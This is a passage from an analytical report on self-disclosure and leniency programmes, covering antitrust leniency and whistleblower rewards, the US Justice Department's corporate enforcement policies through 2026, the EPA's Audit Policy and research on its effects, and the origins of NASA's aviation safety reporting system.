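These findings show that healthy cartels do not routinely collapse because one member rushes to confess. They weaken the case for leniency less, because a report on a cartel that has already ended still lets the authority punish the other members and helps customers recover their money. Most importantly, leniency may make firms too distrustful of each other to form a cartel at all, and a list of reported cartels would not show this effect. Miller's data and the experiments give some support for it, though neither settles the question. The general objection that a lighter penalty encourages offending is weaker here than for most amnesties, because a firm that joins a cartel cannot count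 on being the one that gets immunity.

The other complaint is that the firm that organised the cartel can escape while its followers are punished. American rules refuse leniency to a firm that coerced others or was clearly the leader or originator, but Baer did not know of any case in which the Division had invoked this exclusion.

Excluding ringleaders from leniency satisfies a sense of justice, but they may hold the best evidence. It also means that the other members need not fear that the ringleader will report them. In a 2009 version of the laboratory study, Spagnolo, Fridolfsson and colleagues found that excluding the ringleader left deterrence unchanged but raised prices. A narrower rule that excludes firms that coerced others, like the Commission's since 2002, seems better, because a firm that was forced to join deserves more sympathy than one that accepted an invitation.

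Managers who fixed prices may also keep their jobs. Baer defended this on the grounds that employees who expect to be dismissed will not cooperate, which is much the same reason Siemens had for its amnesty.

### Paying employees to report

On 8 July 2025 the Antitrust Division began offering money to individuals who report cartels. Its Whistleblower Rewards Program pays 15 to 30 percent of the sum recovered when original information leads to criminal fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million. The Division has no authority to pay whistleblowers itself, so it works with the US Postal Service, which does. The offence must therefore have caused the Postal Service identifiable harm, though the harm need not be large, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's New Whistleblower Rewards Program Raises Stakes For Antitrust Compliance*.

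The Division announced its first reward, of $1 million, on 29 January 2026. An anonymous whistleblower had reported bid-rigging and fake bids on an online auction platform for used cars. The platform's owner, EBLOCK, had inherited the scheme when it bought another company in late 2020, and that company's employees had hidden it. Mondaq's *DOJ's First Antitrust Whistleblower Payout Signals A New Enforcement Playbook* reports that EBLOCK rejected the conduct once it found out and later cooperated, but did not take "immediate action" to stop the scheme. It agreed to pay $3.28 million under a deal that postpones prosecution. The case had a slight connection with the Postal Service because the defendant had sent documents about the scheme by post, according to the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and US Postal Service Award First-Ever $1M Payment*.

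Omeed Assefi, who then ran the Division's criminal work, spoke of "a frenzy of people coming forward", but he was promoting the programme and gave no number. One award is little evidence of how many useful reports the programme will produce. The experiments by Bigoni and colleagues suggest that rewards can achieve more than immunity, but their participants were cartel members reporting on themselves and their partners, with much more to lose than a sales clerk who notices something odd about the bids.

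Rewards also put pressure on companies that discover a cartel, because any employee who knows about it may report it first. Once an employee does, the Division has heard about the cartel from another source, and the company can no longer get Type A leniency or the guaranteed protection for its staff. But in September 2025 Assefi also suggested that leniency might soon require applicants to testify before a grand jury and at trial, according to Mondaq's *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment*. That would make confessing more burdensome, and some companies may decide to keep quiet and hope that their employees do too, even though rewards make this riskier.

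## US prosecutors' offers to companies and individuals who report their own crimes

Antitrust leniency works partly because cartel members fear that a partner will confess first. A company that has paid bribes or broken export rules may have no partner who could do so, so American officials have had to offer it other reasons to confess. They first tried this on a large scale in January 1976, when the SEC invited companies to report bribes and other questionable payments.

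### The SEC's programme of 1976

Stanley Sporkin, the SEC's head of enforcement, had watched witnesses at the Watergate hearings describe illegal corporate donations to politicians. He wondered how a public company recorded such a donation in its accounts, according to SEC Actions' *The Origins of the FCPA*. By 1976 the SEC was examining thirty companies over secret payments, and another fifteen had confessed. It then made a general offer to companies that turned themselves in, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*. They had to investigate their own payments and accept tighter controls, and they usually escaped prosecution.

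According to a chronology by Corporate Compliance Insights, 95 American companies had revealed improper payments abroad by the time the SEC published its findings later that year, and 14 injunctions had followed. The 95 may include companies that the SEC had already found, so the figure may overstate how many came forward voluntarily.

Conditions favoured disclosure because bribing a foreign official was not yet a crime for Americans. A company that admitted to it mainly had to answer for misleading its shareholders. Thirty companies were already under examination, and others had good reason to expect the same.

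The disclosures also helped change the law. In its *Report on Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976), the SEC wrote that employees, and often top managers, had known about false records while outside auditors and directors had not. It proposed a ban on falsifying company books. Senator William Proxmire wanted to make foreign bribery a crime, while Senator Frank Church thought compulsory disclosure would deter it. President Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on 19 December 1977. The Act criminalised foreign bribery and required accurate books, so a company that reported a foreign bribe was now confessing to a much more serious offence.

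### From the 2016 pilot to the 2026 policy

In April 2016 the Department of Justice began a one-year pilot for companies that reported breaches of the Act. It made the offer permanent in 2017 and extended it the following year to all corporate cases in its Criminal Division. Under these early versions, a company that disclosed, cooperated and repaired its controls could presume that prosecutors would issue a declination, a decision not to prosecute. Covington's *DOJ's Criminal Division Sweetens the Pot for Companies* (2023) explains that the presumption did not apply if, for example, senior executives had taken part or the company had made a large profit.

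The terms have since become more generous, though not with every change. The percentages below are reductions from the low end of the fine range in the US sentencing guidelines.

| Version | Discloses and meets every condition | Discloses but still faces a penalty | Cooperates without disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Presumption of a declination | 50% | Limited reduction |
| 2023 | Presumption of a declination | Up to 75% | Up to 50% |
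| 2025 | Guaranteed declination | 75% if it acted in good faith | Up to 50% |
| 2026 | Guaranteed declination | 50 to 75% if it acted in good faith | Up to 50% |

A weakness of the 2023 terms was that a company that reported its own crime late could get little more off its fine than one that never reported. Albemarle, a chemicals company, made about $98.5 million from bribery in Vietnam, Indonesia and India, and took 16 months to report what it had found, according to Mondaq (2023). Prosecutors considered that too slow for a declination but took 45 percent off the fine. SAP, a German software company, had not disclosed its misconduct but received 40 percent off for cooperating, according to the Department of Justice's *Transparency in Criminal Division Enforcement*. Albemarle also got a milder form of settlement than SAP.

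In late 2024 the department told prosecutors to give more weight to disclosures made in good faith but too late. The 2025 version set the discount for such companies at 75 percent, compared with the 50 percent available to those that never disclosed. The 2026 version partly reversed this, and a late discloser may now receive only 50 percent, the same discount as a company that never disclosed but cooperated fully once prosecutors found it.

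The other major change in 2025 was a guarantee that prosecutors "will decline" a case that meets the conditions. Previously there was only a presumption that they would decline, which left them room to prosecute. But only the Criminal Division made this guarantee, and Subject to Inquiry (2025) pointed out that other offices led most corporate investigations.

On 10 March 2026 the department extended the policy to all its prosecutors except those handling antitrust crimes. The department-wide policy apparently replaced a corporate programme that the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which covers Wall Street, had announced two weeks earlier. Matthew Galeotti, who ran the Criminal Division when it issued the 2025 version, said certainty mattered as much as the policy itself, because lawyers have to tell clients what to expect (quoted in the National Law Review's *DOJ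 Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*).

### What a company must do for a declination

The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* lists four conditions. Much of the detail below comes from its *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* of May 2025. The 2026 version keeps the core of that policy.

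1. Voluntary disclosure. The company must report promptly to criminal prosecutors, before exposure is imminent. The department must not already know about the misconduct, and the company must not have had a prior duty to report it. Telling only a regulator generally does not count.

2. Full cooperation. The company must hand over all relevant facts that legal privilege does not protect, including facts about everyone involved, whatever their rank. It must say which source supplied each fact and make staff available for interviews.

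3. Repair. It must find the cause, discipline those responsible and their supervisors, and improve its controls. It must also keep business records, including messages on apps that delete them automatically.

4. No aggravating circumstances. These include an especially serious offence, misconduct throughout the company and severe harm. A criminal case against the company in the past five years also counts, as does an older one over similar misconduct. Prosecutors can still decline to prosecute despite these circumstances, but they no longer have to.

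Even when prosecutors decline to charge a company, it must give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. If the company acted in good faith but reported too late, or if aggravating circumstances rule out a declination, prosecutors will normally offer a non-prosecution agreement, a contract in which they promise not to bring charges as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement should last less than three years and should not require an outside compliance monitor. Particularly egregious or multiple aggravating circumstances can rule out this agreement too. In all remaining cases, prosecutors choose the outcome, and any discount on the fine cannot exceed 50 percent, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026).

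Suppose a company has made $10 million from bribes and faces a fine range that starts at $20 million. If it reports the bribes and prosecutors decline to charge it, it repays the $10 million and nothing more. If it stays silent and prosecutors find the bribes, it can still cooperate and get half off the fine, for a total of $20 million including the repayment. Based on these payments alone, the company should disclose only if it puts the chance of discovery above 50 percent. If it expects prosecutors to judge its report late, it can expect to pay $15 million to $20 million, and the threshold rises to between 75 and 100 percent. Criminal charges can cost a company far more than the fine, which makes disclosure more attractive than these figures suggest. Still, a company that has hesitated for a year has much less reason to report than one that has just found the bribes.

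Companies that report late can face penalties, as Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, did. Its employees in Russia allegedly supplied a Russian weapons manufacturer and hid this from compliance staff. The company received a whistleblower's report in April 2022 and investigated, but told prosecutors only in October, days before a journalist published the story. In October 2026 it settled for a fine of about $488,000 and forfeiture of the same amount, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). The non-prosecution agreement runs for three years, although the policy calls for a shorter term. The Treasury separately imposed a $1.53 million penalty, which prosecutors could not waive.

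### Whistleblower rewards and the 120-day rule

In August 2024 the Justice Department began a three-year pilot that pays whistleblowers for information about corporate crime. These rewards make silence riskier for a company. Suppose five employees know about a bribe, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it to prosecutors. The chance that at least one reports it is 41 percent. If rewards raise each employee's chance to 20 percent, the combined chance rises to 67 percent. In the earlier example, that increase is enough to make disclosure cheaper than silence for a company that can still expect a declination.

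But an employee who reports first could also weaken the company's reason to confess, as in antitrust cases. The department avoided this problem elsewhere with an exception that lets a company earn a declination when a whistleblower reports both internally and to the department, even if the department heard first. The company must report within 120 days of receiving the internal complaint and meet the other conditions.

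For example, an employee tells her company about a bribe on 1 March and writes to prosecutors on 10 March. The company has until 29 June to report the bribe itself. It probably does not know about her letter, so it is safest to treat every credible internal complaint as the start of the 120 days. Since 2026 it must also report "as soon as reasonably practicable", and within 120 days at the latest, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. A company that confirms the bribe in April and waits until late June may therefore be too late.

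The exception doesn't help a company whose employee goes only to prosecutors, so companies have a practical reason to make internal reporting easy and to treat internal whistleblowers well.

Defence lawyers objected to the deadline when it was new. Hogan Lovells' *It’s the final countdown... for self-disclosure under DOJ’s amended Corporate Enforcement Policy* argues that 120 days is short for assessing a complex allegation such as foreign bribery, and that companies may therefore make costly disclosures. The objection has some merit when the evidence is spread over several countries, but the department accepts reports before an internal investigation is complete. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, received a declination in June 2026 even though it disclosed before finishing its own investigation. The larger drawback of reporting early is that the company may bring prosecutors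 into a matter that turns out to be minor.

### Pilots for people who took part

The rewards are meant for people who did not take part in the crime. Participants need protection from prosecution, and in 2024 two parts of the Justice Department began to offer it on published terms. The Southern District of New York announced its programme in January, and it took effect in February. The Criminal Division followed with a pilot on 15 April. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Criminal Division Initiates Self-Disclosure Pilot Program for Individuals* places the pilot in the same series of whistleblower schemes.

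Under *The Criminal Division's Pilot Program on Voluntary Self-Disclosures for Individuals* (Department of Justice, 2024), a person who meets every condition "will receive" a non-prosecution agreement. He must describe his whole part in the crime and any other misconduct he knows about, give up his profits and compensate victims. He must also be able to give substantial help in prosecuting people or companies at least as culpable as he is, which someone who acted alone cannot do. This help may mean testifying in court or working under the direction of investigators.

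The information must be new to the entire department, not only to the Criminal Division, and it must not be public. It must concern one of six kinds of crime:

- crimes by financial institutions or their insiders, such as money laundering
- fraud affecting the integrity of financial markets
- foreign bribery
- health care fraud or illegal kickbacks
- fraud in federal contracts
- bribery of American officials

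For health care and contract fraud, any private company involved must have at least 50 employees.

The pilot excludes chief executives, chief financial officers and whoever organised or led the scheme. It also excludes government officials and anyone with a previous felony conviction or any conviction for fraud or dishonesty. It does not cover crimes involving violence, terrorism, certain sexual offences or substantial harm to patients. A manager one level below the chief financial officer can qualify, as some fairly senior managers could at Siemens.

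An employee meets the published conditions only if he reports before his employer does, because his information must be new to the department. The company must also name him to earn its own declination. A participant who confesses to his company and waits for it to act may therefore help it escape prosecution and lose his own claim to an agreement. The 120-day exception protects companies when an employee reports first, but the pilot contains no equivalent for individuals.

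A person who discloses a crime cannot tell what the department already knows. If prosecutors have already opened an investigation, his report doesn't qualify, and he has admitted a crime. They can still use their general discretion to offer him an agreement, but he has no right to one. Even a person who meets every condition cannot enforce the promise in court, because the department issued it as internal guidance that creates no legal rights. A careful lawyer would try to learn whether the offer was open before revealing the client's name, but the pilot has no marker like the one in antitrust cases.

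In January 2026, the department's web page still described the *Criminal Division Pilot Program On Voluntary Self-Disclosures For Individuals* as open, but the pilot's status since then is unclear. The March 2026 corporate policy replaced offices' separate policies for companies, so it did not necessarily end either pilot for individuals.

It is also unclear how many people have used these offers. The Criminal Division undertook to collect anonymised statistics on disclosures and to use them in deciding whether to extend, change or end its pilot. A count of users alone would not show the pilot's effect, because prosecutors had long given non-prosecution agreements to cooperating witnesses case by case. Assessing that effect requires an estimate of how many people reported crimes that prosecutors would otherwise have missed.

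### What companies disclosed and who was charged

At least three companies received declinations under the 2026 policy in its first five months. Balt, a French maker of medical devices, received the first on 19 March. Bosch received one in June, in a case about exports to a Chinese company on an American trade blacklist. Campus Eye Management, an optometry business in New Jersey, received one in July, as Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* reports. Including the Extreme Networks agreement, there are four known outcomes.

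These cases don't show how often disclosure leads to a declination. In its 2025 policy, the department promised to publish every declination, but a list of declinations leaves out companies that disclosed and are still waiting, and those whose reports led to no action. Suppose the department announces 10 declinations. If 12 companies disclosed, a board can feel fairly safe in following them, but if 60 did, it should hesitate. A board should also consider the wait for an answer, which was four years for Extreme Networks.

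Companies have some reason to be unsure how quickly they must disclose to receive credit. *What the Enforcement Record Says About ‘Timely’ Disclosure* (Gaskin, 2026) examines nearly two dozen enforcement actions. In nine of them the company received credit for disclosing in time, but only two included a measurable period. In several others, a whistleblower, a press report or another investigation had already exposed the matter before the company acted. Lawyers can therefore tell a client that speed is essential, but often cannot say how many weeks the client can safely take.

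Critics of corporate leniency argue that it lets companies buy their way out of prosecution. Balt fits that description fairly well. Haynes Boone's *DOJ New Business-Friendly Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that the government declined to prosecute although it had conclusive evidence of wrongdoing. Balt gave up about $1.2 million, according to Cadwalader's *DOJ Issues First Declination under New Department-Wide CEP in FCPA Matter* (2026). Apart from its legal costs, a company that only hands back its profit is little worse off than if it had never committed the crime. Executives who expect this outcome can wait before deciding whether to report, like the tax evaders in Langenmayr's model.

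The department replies that leniency for companies helps it to prosecute the people responsible. Argentieri, who then headed the division, wrote in *Criminal Division’s Voluntary Self-Disclosures Pilot Program for Individuals* that companies act only through individuals and cannot go to jail. The duty to name everyone involved supports this argument, as does Balt, in which prosecutors indicted two people whom they accuse of disguising bribes to a doctor at a French state hospital as consulting fees and bonuses. An executive who risks prison has reason not to pay a bribe, even if his employer would only have to make a refund.

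It is unclear whether the policy leads to more such charges. When the Department of Justice announced the 2026 version, it claimed that disclosures help it to pursue culpable individuals quickly, but gave no figures. The Bosch and Extreme Networks settlements leave individuals open to prosecution, but prosecutors may not charge them, and American prosecutors have little prospect of arresting employees who remain in Russia. A fair test would compare how many people prosecutors charge in cases that companies report with how many they charge in similar cases that investigators discover on their own. It would also have to allow for crimes that would have stayed hidden without the offer, since nobody would have faced charges for them.

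## Environmental violations that companies find and report themselves

The Justice Department's policy lets a company that reports a crime in time give up its profit from the crime and avoid further punishment. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a similar safe harbour, called the Audit Policy, since January 1996. It mainly covers civil violations, such as unlawful discharges and missing paperwork.

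Regulators need companies to look for their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reports, for example, that Occidental Petroleum had to check 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas plants. But a company that looks also creates evidence against itself. A disgruntled employee may pass the results to the EPA, or an opponent in a lawsuit may demand them. In several well-publicised cases, companies told regulators about emissions they had thought harmless and received significant fines. Industry called for protection, some states passed laws to provide it, and the EPA responded with its own policy in December 1995.

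### Nine conditions

An EPA penalty has two parts. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the rules, and the other, which the agency calls the gravity component, punishes the company. EPA's revised policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), waives the entire gravity component for a company that meets nine conditions.

1. Systematic discovery. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for checking its own compliance.

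2. Voluntary discovery. The law did not already require the monitoring that revealed the violation. A company gets no credit for reporting what a compulsory emissions monitor recorded.

3. Prompt disclosure. The company tells the EPA in writing within 21 days, or sooner if the law sets a shorter limit.

4. Independent discovery. It reports before an inspection or investigation begins, before a citizens' group gives notice of a lawsuit, and before a whistleblower tells the government.

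5. Correction. It normally fixes the violation within 60 days of discovery, and repairs any harm.

6. Prevention. It agrees in writing to take steps against a recurrence.

7. No repeat violations. The same facility has not had the same or a closely related violation in the past three years, and the company has not had a pattern of them across several sites in the past five.

8. No excluded violations. The violation did not cause serious harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or breach a court order or settlement. By 2000 the EPA had never refused anyone credit because of harm or danger.

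9. Cooperation. The company gives the EPA the information it needs to apply the policy.

A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery still has 75 percent of the punitive part waived.

Companies originally had 10 days to disclose a violation. Of the first 274 disclosures, 53 arrived late, and about half of the late ones met every other condition, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. The EPA extended the period to 21 days in 2000. The period starts when any officer, director, employee or agent has reasonable grounds to think that a violation may have occurred. If a technician notices a leak and tells nobody, the company can therefore lose its discount before any manager hears of the problem.

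The EPA's policy offers nothing to an employee who speaks up. The agency will generally not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the last eight conditions, provided that it acted in good faith and its senior managers did not knowingly take part. But the EPA can still recommend charges against individuals, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute them or the company. If an employee goes to the EPA before the company does, the company no longer qualifies for a reduced penalty. The policy has no equivalent of the Justice Department's 120-day exception for companies whose employees report first.

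### What a plant would pay

Suppose a plant finds that it has released a chemical unlawfully and never reported it. The plant saved $50,000 by not installing the necessary controls, and the punitive penalty would be $200,000. The release did no serious harm.

| What happens | Profit recovered | Punitive part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant discloses and meets all nine conditions | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
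| It discloses but had no systematic audit | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| It stays silent and the EPA catches it | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

A company that meets all the conditions lowers its expected penalty by disclosing if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. Without a systematic audit, the threshold is 40 percent. This comparison leaves out the cost of the repair, which a company can postpone by not disclosing. The company may also have less than 21 days to decide, because the law requires companies to report unpermitted releases of hazardous substances immediately.

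The EPA gives two reasons for still collecting the $50,000. If companies could keep the money they saved by delaying compliance, they would have less reason to comply on time, just as taxpayers would pay late if nobody charged them interest. Letting violators keep the money would also be unfair to competitors, because a plant that spent $50,000 on controls at the outset would be $50,000 worse off than the violator. The agency can waive this part of the penalty too, but only where the gain is insignificant.

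These are good reasons, but recovering the profit makes the offer least attractive for the violations that saved the most money. Suppose the plant had saved $200,000 and faced a punitive penalty of only $50,000. The total is still $250,000, but disclosure now removes just $50,000 of it, so the plant is better off disclosing only if it puts the chance of discovery above 80 percent. Pfaff and Sanchirico give the general rule that a company that meets every condition does better to disclose when x > 1 − p, where x is the punitive share of the penalty and p is the chance of discovery, regardless of the size of the total penalty.

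The rule favours disclosure of missing paperwork, because a company that fails to file a form saves little more than clerical and legal costs. A company that operates without pollution controls may save a great deal. GTE, a telephone company, disclosed that it had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. It had gained only $52,264, and the EPA waived a punitive penalty of $2.38 million. On those figures, disclosure made sense for GTE even if it thought the chance of being caught was only about 2 percent.

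### Thousands of disclosures, mostly about paperwork

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA described use of the policy as widespread. In its survey of users, 88 percent said they would use the policy again. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* points out that the survey covered a small number of companies, all of which had volunteered to answer and had already made disclosures. It could not show why other companies had not used the policy, or whether the disclosed violations mattered.

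The number of violations a company reports can be misleading. An EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations at 314 GTE facilities, of which 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries and 89 were failures to have plans for preventing diesel spills. Ten other telecommunications companies then settled about 1,300 more violations, also mostly failures to report.

Pfaff and Sanchirico tested whether GTE was typical. They classified about 3,400 violations in 137 Audit Policy cases up to 1999 and compared them with violations the EPA found by its usual methods. The fines below are averages per violation, before any discount for disclosure.

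| How the EPA dealt with the violation | Share concerning reports or records | Average fine |
|---|---|---|
| Under the Audit Policy | 92% | $5,674 |
| Ordinary case decided within the agency | 18% | $17,800 |
| Ordinary case in court | 4% | $527,236 |

Their figures suggest that disclosures under the policy supplied about 17 percent of all the violations they could classify by type, but only about 2 percent of those that went beyond paperwork, some 290 out of 14,000. Judging the policy by its share of all violations would therefore overestimate its contribution to finding pollution roughly eightfold.

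A few companies dominate the data, since three cases account for 1,493 of the disclosed violations. But paperwork violations still predominate when each case counts only once. The fines are less reliable evidence, because about half of the ordinary cases had no fine on record and a fine measures severity only roughly. Still, disclosed violations also drew lower average fines than ordinary ones under almost every individual law.

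Paperwork can matter a good deal, because fire crews need to know what chemicals a plant stores before they enter it. An unreported store of a highly toxic chemical may be more dangerous than a slow leak of a mild one. For two of the reporting duties that companies most often disclosed breaking, the average fine was higher in Audit Policy cases than in ordinary ones. But violations of these two duties made up only about 2 percent of those disclosed.

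### Why the serious violations stayed hidden

The way the EPA divides the penalty is a good explanation for the gap, and the few cases with enough detail support it. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the profit component in seven cases besides GTE, and in five of them it was 2 percent or less of the total penalty. But companies chose to disclose the violations in all seven, so these cases cannot show what the penalties would have been for violations that companies did not disclose.

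Lawsuits probably contributed too. American environmental laws often let citizens sue polluters. A company that discloses and corrects a missing report usually gives them nothing to sue over, whereas one that admits to illegal discharges into a river may face a claim for the damage. The risk of being sued after disclosure therefore falls mainly on companies with serious violations to report.

The policy must also exclude some pollution, because it gives plants no credit for reporting excess emissions found through measurements that the law already requires. This rule is sensible, since the EPA should not have to give credit for information it is already entitled to, but it means that part of the gap comes from the policy's design rather than from companies' reluctance.

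Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that some companies may have disclosed minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones. A company that hands over 600 missing forms might hope to look cooperative and avoid an inspection. They found no direct evidence of this, and conversations with EPA staff were inconclusive.

The EPA's count also misses some environmental benefits, because a company may audit itself, fix what it finds and tell nobody. Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that the agency should encourage such audits by lowering the fine whenever a company's own investigation helped the EPA catch it, even if the company had not disclosed the violation.

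In the example above, suppose that the EPA has a 10 percent chance of finding the release if the plant never audits, and a 30 percent chance once audit records exist. Auditing then raises the expected penalty for a plant that stays silent from $25,000 to $75,000. Disclosing on the best terms costs $50,000, which is still twice the expected cost of never auditing. If the EPA cut the fine for an audited plant to about $83,000, the expected penalty would return to $25,000 and the plant would lose nothing by auditing. The EPA would also have to require prompt repairs, or a company could find a leak, leave it unrepaired and still claim the lower fine.

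### Do inspections prompt disclosure?

If companies weigh the consequences of disclosure against the risk of discovery, those that were recently inspected should be more willing to disclose. Consistent with this, *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to use the Audit Policy if regulators had recently subjected them to enforcement measures.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reached the opposite conclusion, that inspections and enforcement did not appear to increase disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not use the policy but whose violations came to light in the same period. Large companies were more likely than small ones to use the policy, and they mostly used it for violations of reporting requirements, as Pfaff and Sanchirico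 had also found.

The choice of comparison group weakens the second result. Regulators presumably discovered many of the 551 non-disclosers through inspections, so that group would have had many inspections simply because of how it was chosen. The comparison could therefore hide a real effect of inspections on disclosure. Short and Toffel's finding also fits the evidence on tax evaders and cartels better, so it seems more likely to be right.

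### What disclosers did next

Even a minor disclosure could be valuable if it identified companies that regulators could safely inspect less often. Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that disclosed violations. These companies also improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that they deserved the lighter scrutiny.

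Facilities that promised to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But in an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of better performance and lighter scrutiny only among facilities with clean records, and no evidence of either among those with a history of problems.

This is some evidence against the idea that companies disclose trivial violations to distract the EPA, because the facilities with the most to hide do not seem to have gained lighter scrutiny. But it also means the policy had no visible effect on the facilities where improvement mattered most. Even at the cleaner facilities, something other than disclosure may have caused the improvement. For example, a company that has just hired a capable environmental manager may both disclose old violations and pollute less.

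*Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes another study by the same researchers, which found that companies keep their promises to police themselves mainly when regulators continue to watch them. If regulators stop inspecting a company for too long after it discloses a violation, they could remove the pressure that made its promise believable.

### The fight over audit secrecy

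Many companies wanted more than the reduced penalties that the Audit Policy offers. The policy is guidance, so a company cannot enforce it in court. It neither waives the part of the penalty that recovers the company's profit from the violation nor rules out prosecution. Industry lobbied the states for two stronger protections: a privilege that keeps audit documents out of court, and immunity from penalties for violations that a company reports and corrects.

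Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993. By August 2001, according to an EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce, 20 states had both privilege and immunity laws, five had only privilege, and Rhode Island had only immunity.

The EPA opposed both privilege and immunity laws. An audit report may explain what caused a violation, how much harm it did and how to prevent another, and a privilege can hide all of this from investigators and from people injured by the pollution. Immunity stops a state from imposing a penalty that fits the offence, even though federal law requires states to be able to do so. The agency threatened to withdraw regulatory powers from states whose laws went too far. It also argued that such laws were unnecessary, because the Audit Policy gave companies enough reason to police themselves without secrecy. It promised to continue its practice, dating from 1986,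 of not routinely requesting audit reports as a way to start investigations.

That assurance does not bind citizens who sue, and the EPA can still demand information from an audit if it has independent evidence of a violation. Legal scholars disagreed about how to fill these gaps. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite Dana, who argued in 1996 that privileges would weaken companies' reasons to prevent and repair violations. They also cite Orts and Murray, who proposed in 1997 that companies should get a privilege only if they audited under a disclosure system supervised by the EPA.

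Short and Toffel's 2008 study found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations where doing so gave them immunity. This supports industry's claim that the federal offer was too weak for some companies, though the additional disclosures were not necessarily important ones.

Immunity is easier to justify than privilege. A company normally has to report and correct a violation to receive immunity, so the regulator at least learns what happened. Privilege can protect a company that reads its own audit and neither corrects nor reports the violations it found. An audit that nobody acts on does little for the people living next to the plant, even if, as defenders of privilege usually argue, the company would not have audited without it.

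### Automatic processing and the policy in 2026

The EPA received more disclosures than it could promptly handle. In December 2015 it opened an online system, described in EPA's *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015), which sorts disclosures into two categories. The first covers most violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, the law on reporting hazardous chemicals, if the company meets every condition. About half of all disclosures concerned reporting under this law. Once the company certifies that it has corrected the violation, the system automatically confirms that the company owes no penalty, and the EPA spot-checks the results.

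All other disclosures get only a letter acknowledging receipt, and the EPA decides whether the company qualifies for a discount only if it later considers enforcement. The plant in the example would get this letter, because automatic confirmation does not cover unreported chemical releases. It would have reported the release without knowing whether it owed $50,000 or $250,000, while a company with a missing form could be sure of paying nothing. The system saves staff time, but it gives the most certainty to companies with the least serious violations.

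The EPA also began to presume that it would release disclosures to the public on request, even before resolving them. It expected this to do little harm, since companies whose violations are wholly in the past face little risk of a citizen suit. The risk is greater for companies that are still polluting.

The policy remained in force in 2026 with the same nine conditions. The EPA now requires companies to use the online system for all disclosures except those of potential crimes and those by new owners who find civil violations at facilities they have recently bought. A 2008 policy gives new owners additional penalty relief. It makes sense to treat them generously because they can report a predecessor's violations without admitting fault of their own.

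The EPA's approach to enforcement has changed more than the policy itself. On 5 December 2025 Craig Pritzlaff, its acting head of enforcement, told staff to put compliance ahead of prolonged negotiation and aggressive enforcement, according to Fish and Walkley's *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (2026). *EPA's "Compliance First" Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities*, which the law firm Butler Snow wrote for its clients, urges companies to disclose while this approach lasts. Mondaq's *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* criticises the memo for being vague and for offering neither an audit privilege nor a change in penalties.

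Companies that expect tougher enforcement later have some reason to clear up old violations now. For others, the change could make silence more attractive. The EPA already waived the whole punitive part of the penalty for companies that met every condition, so it can offer little more for disclosure, but it can easily weaken the threat of penalties for companies that are caught. If the plant in the example expected a punitive penalty of only $100,000 when caught, disclosure would be worthwhile only if it saw at least a 33 percent chance of discovery, up from 20 percent. Fewer inspections would make even a 20 percent chance harder to reach.

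## Confidential reporting by pilots and other aviation staff

The EPA both receives a company's disclosure and sets the company's penalty. American aviation splits these jobs between two agencies. Under a safe harbour called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has operated since 1976, a pilot who makes a mistake can report it to the space agency, NASA, which has no power to punish him. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can fine him or suspend his licence, but it has promised not to ask NASA who he is.

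### A crash that another crew had narrowly avoided

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines.

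The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. On an early form, it promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. But pilots had to send their reports to the agency that could ground them. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA recognised its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. In August 1975 the FAA agreed to pay for NASA to receive and analyse the reports. NASA opened the system on 15 April 1976 and at first received about 400 reports a month. Showing that pilots trusted NASA more would require comparing that figure with the number of reports the FAA had received on its own.

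### What happens to a report

Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude and his aircraft descends 400 feet too low. Nobody is hurt, and he reports the error. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next.

1. Filing. He completes a form, usually online, which takes about half an hour. The top part, the identification strip, holds his name and contact details. To qualify for a waiver of any penalty, he must file within 10 days.

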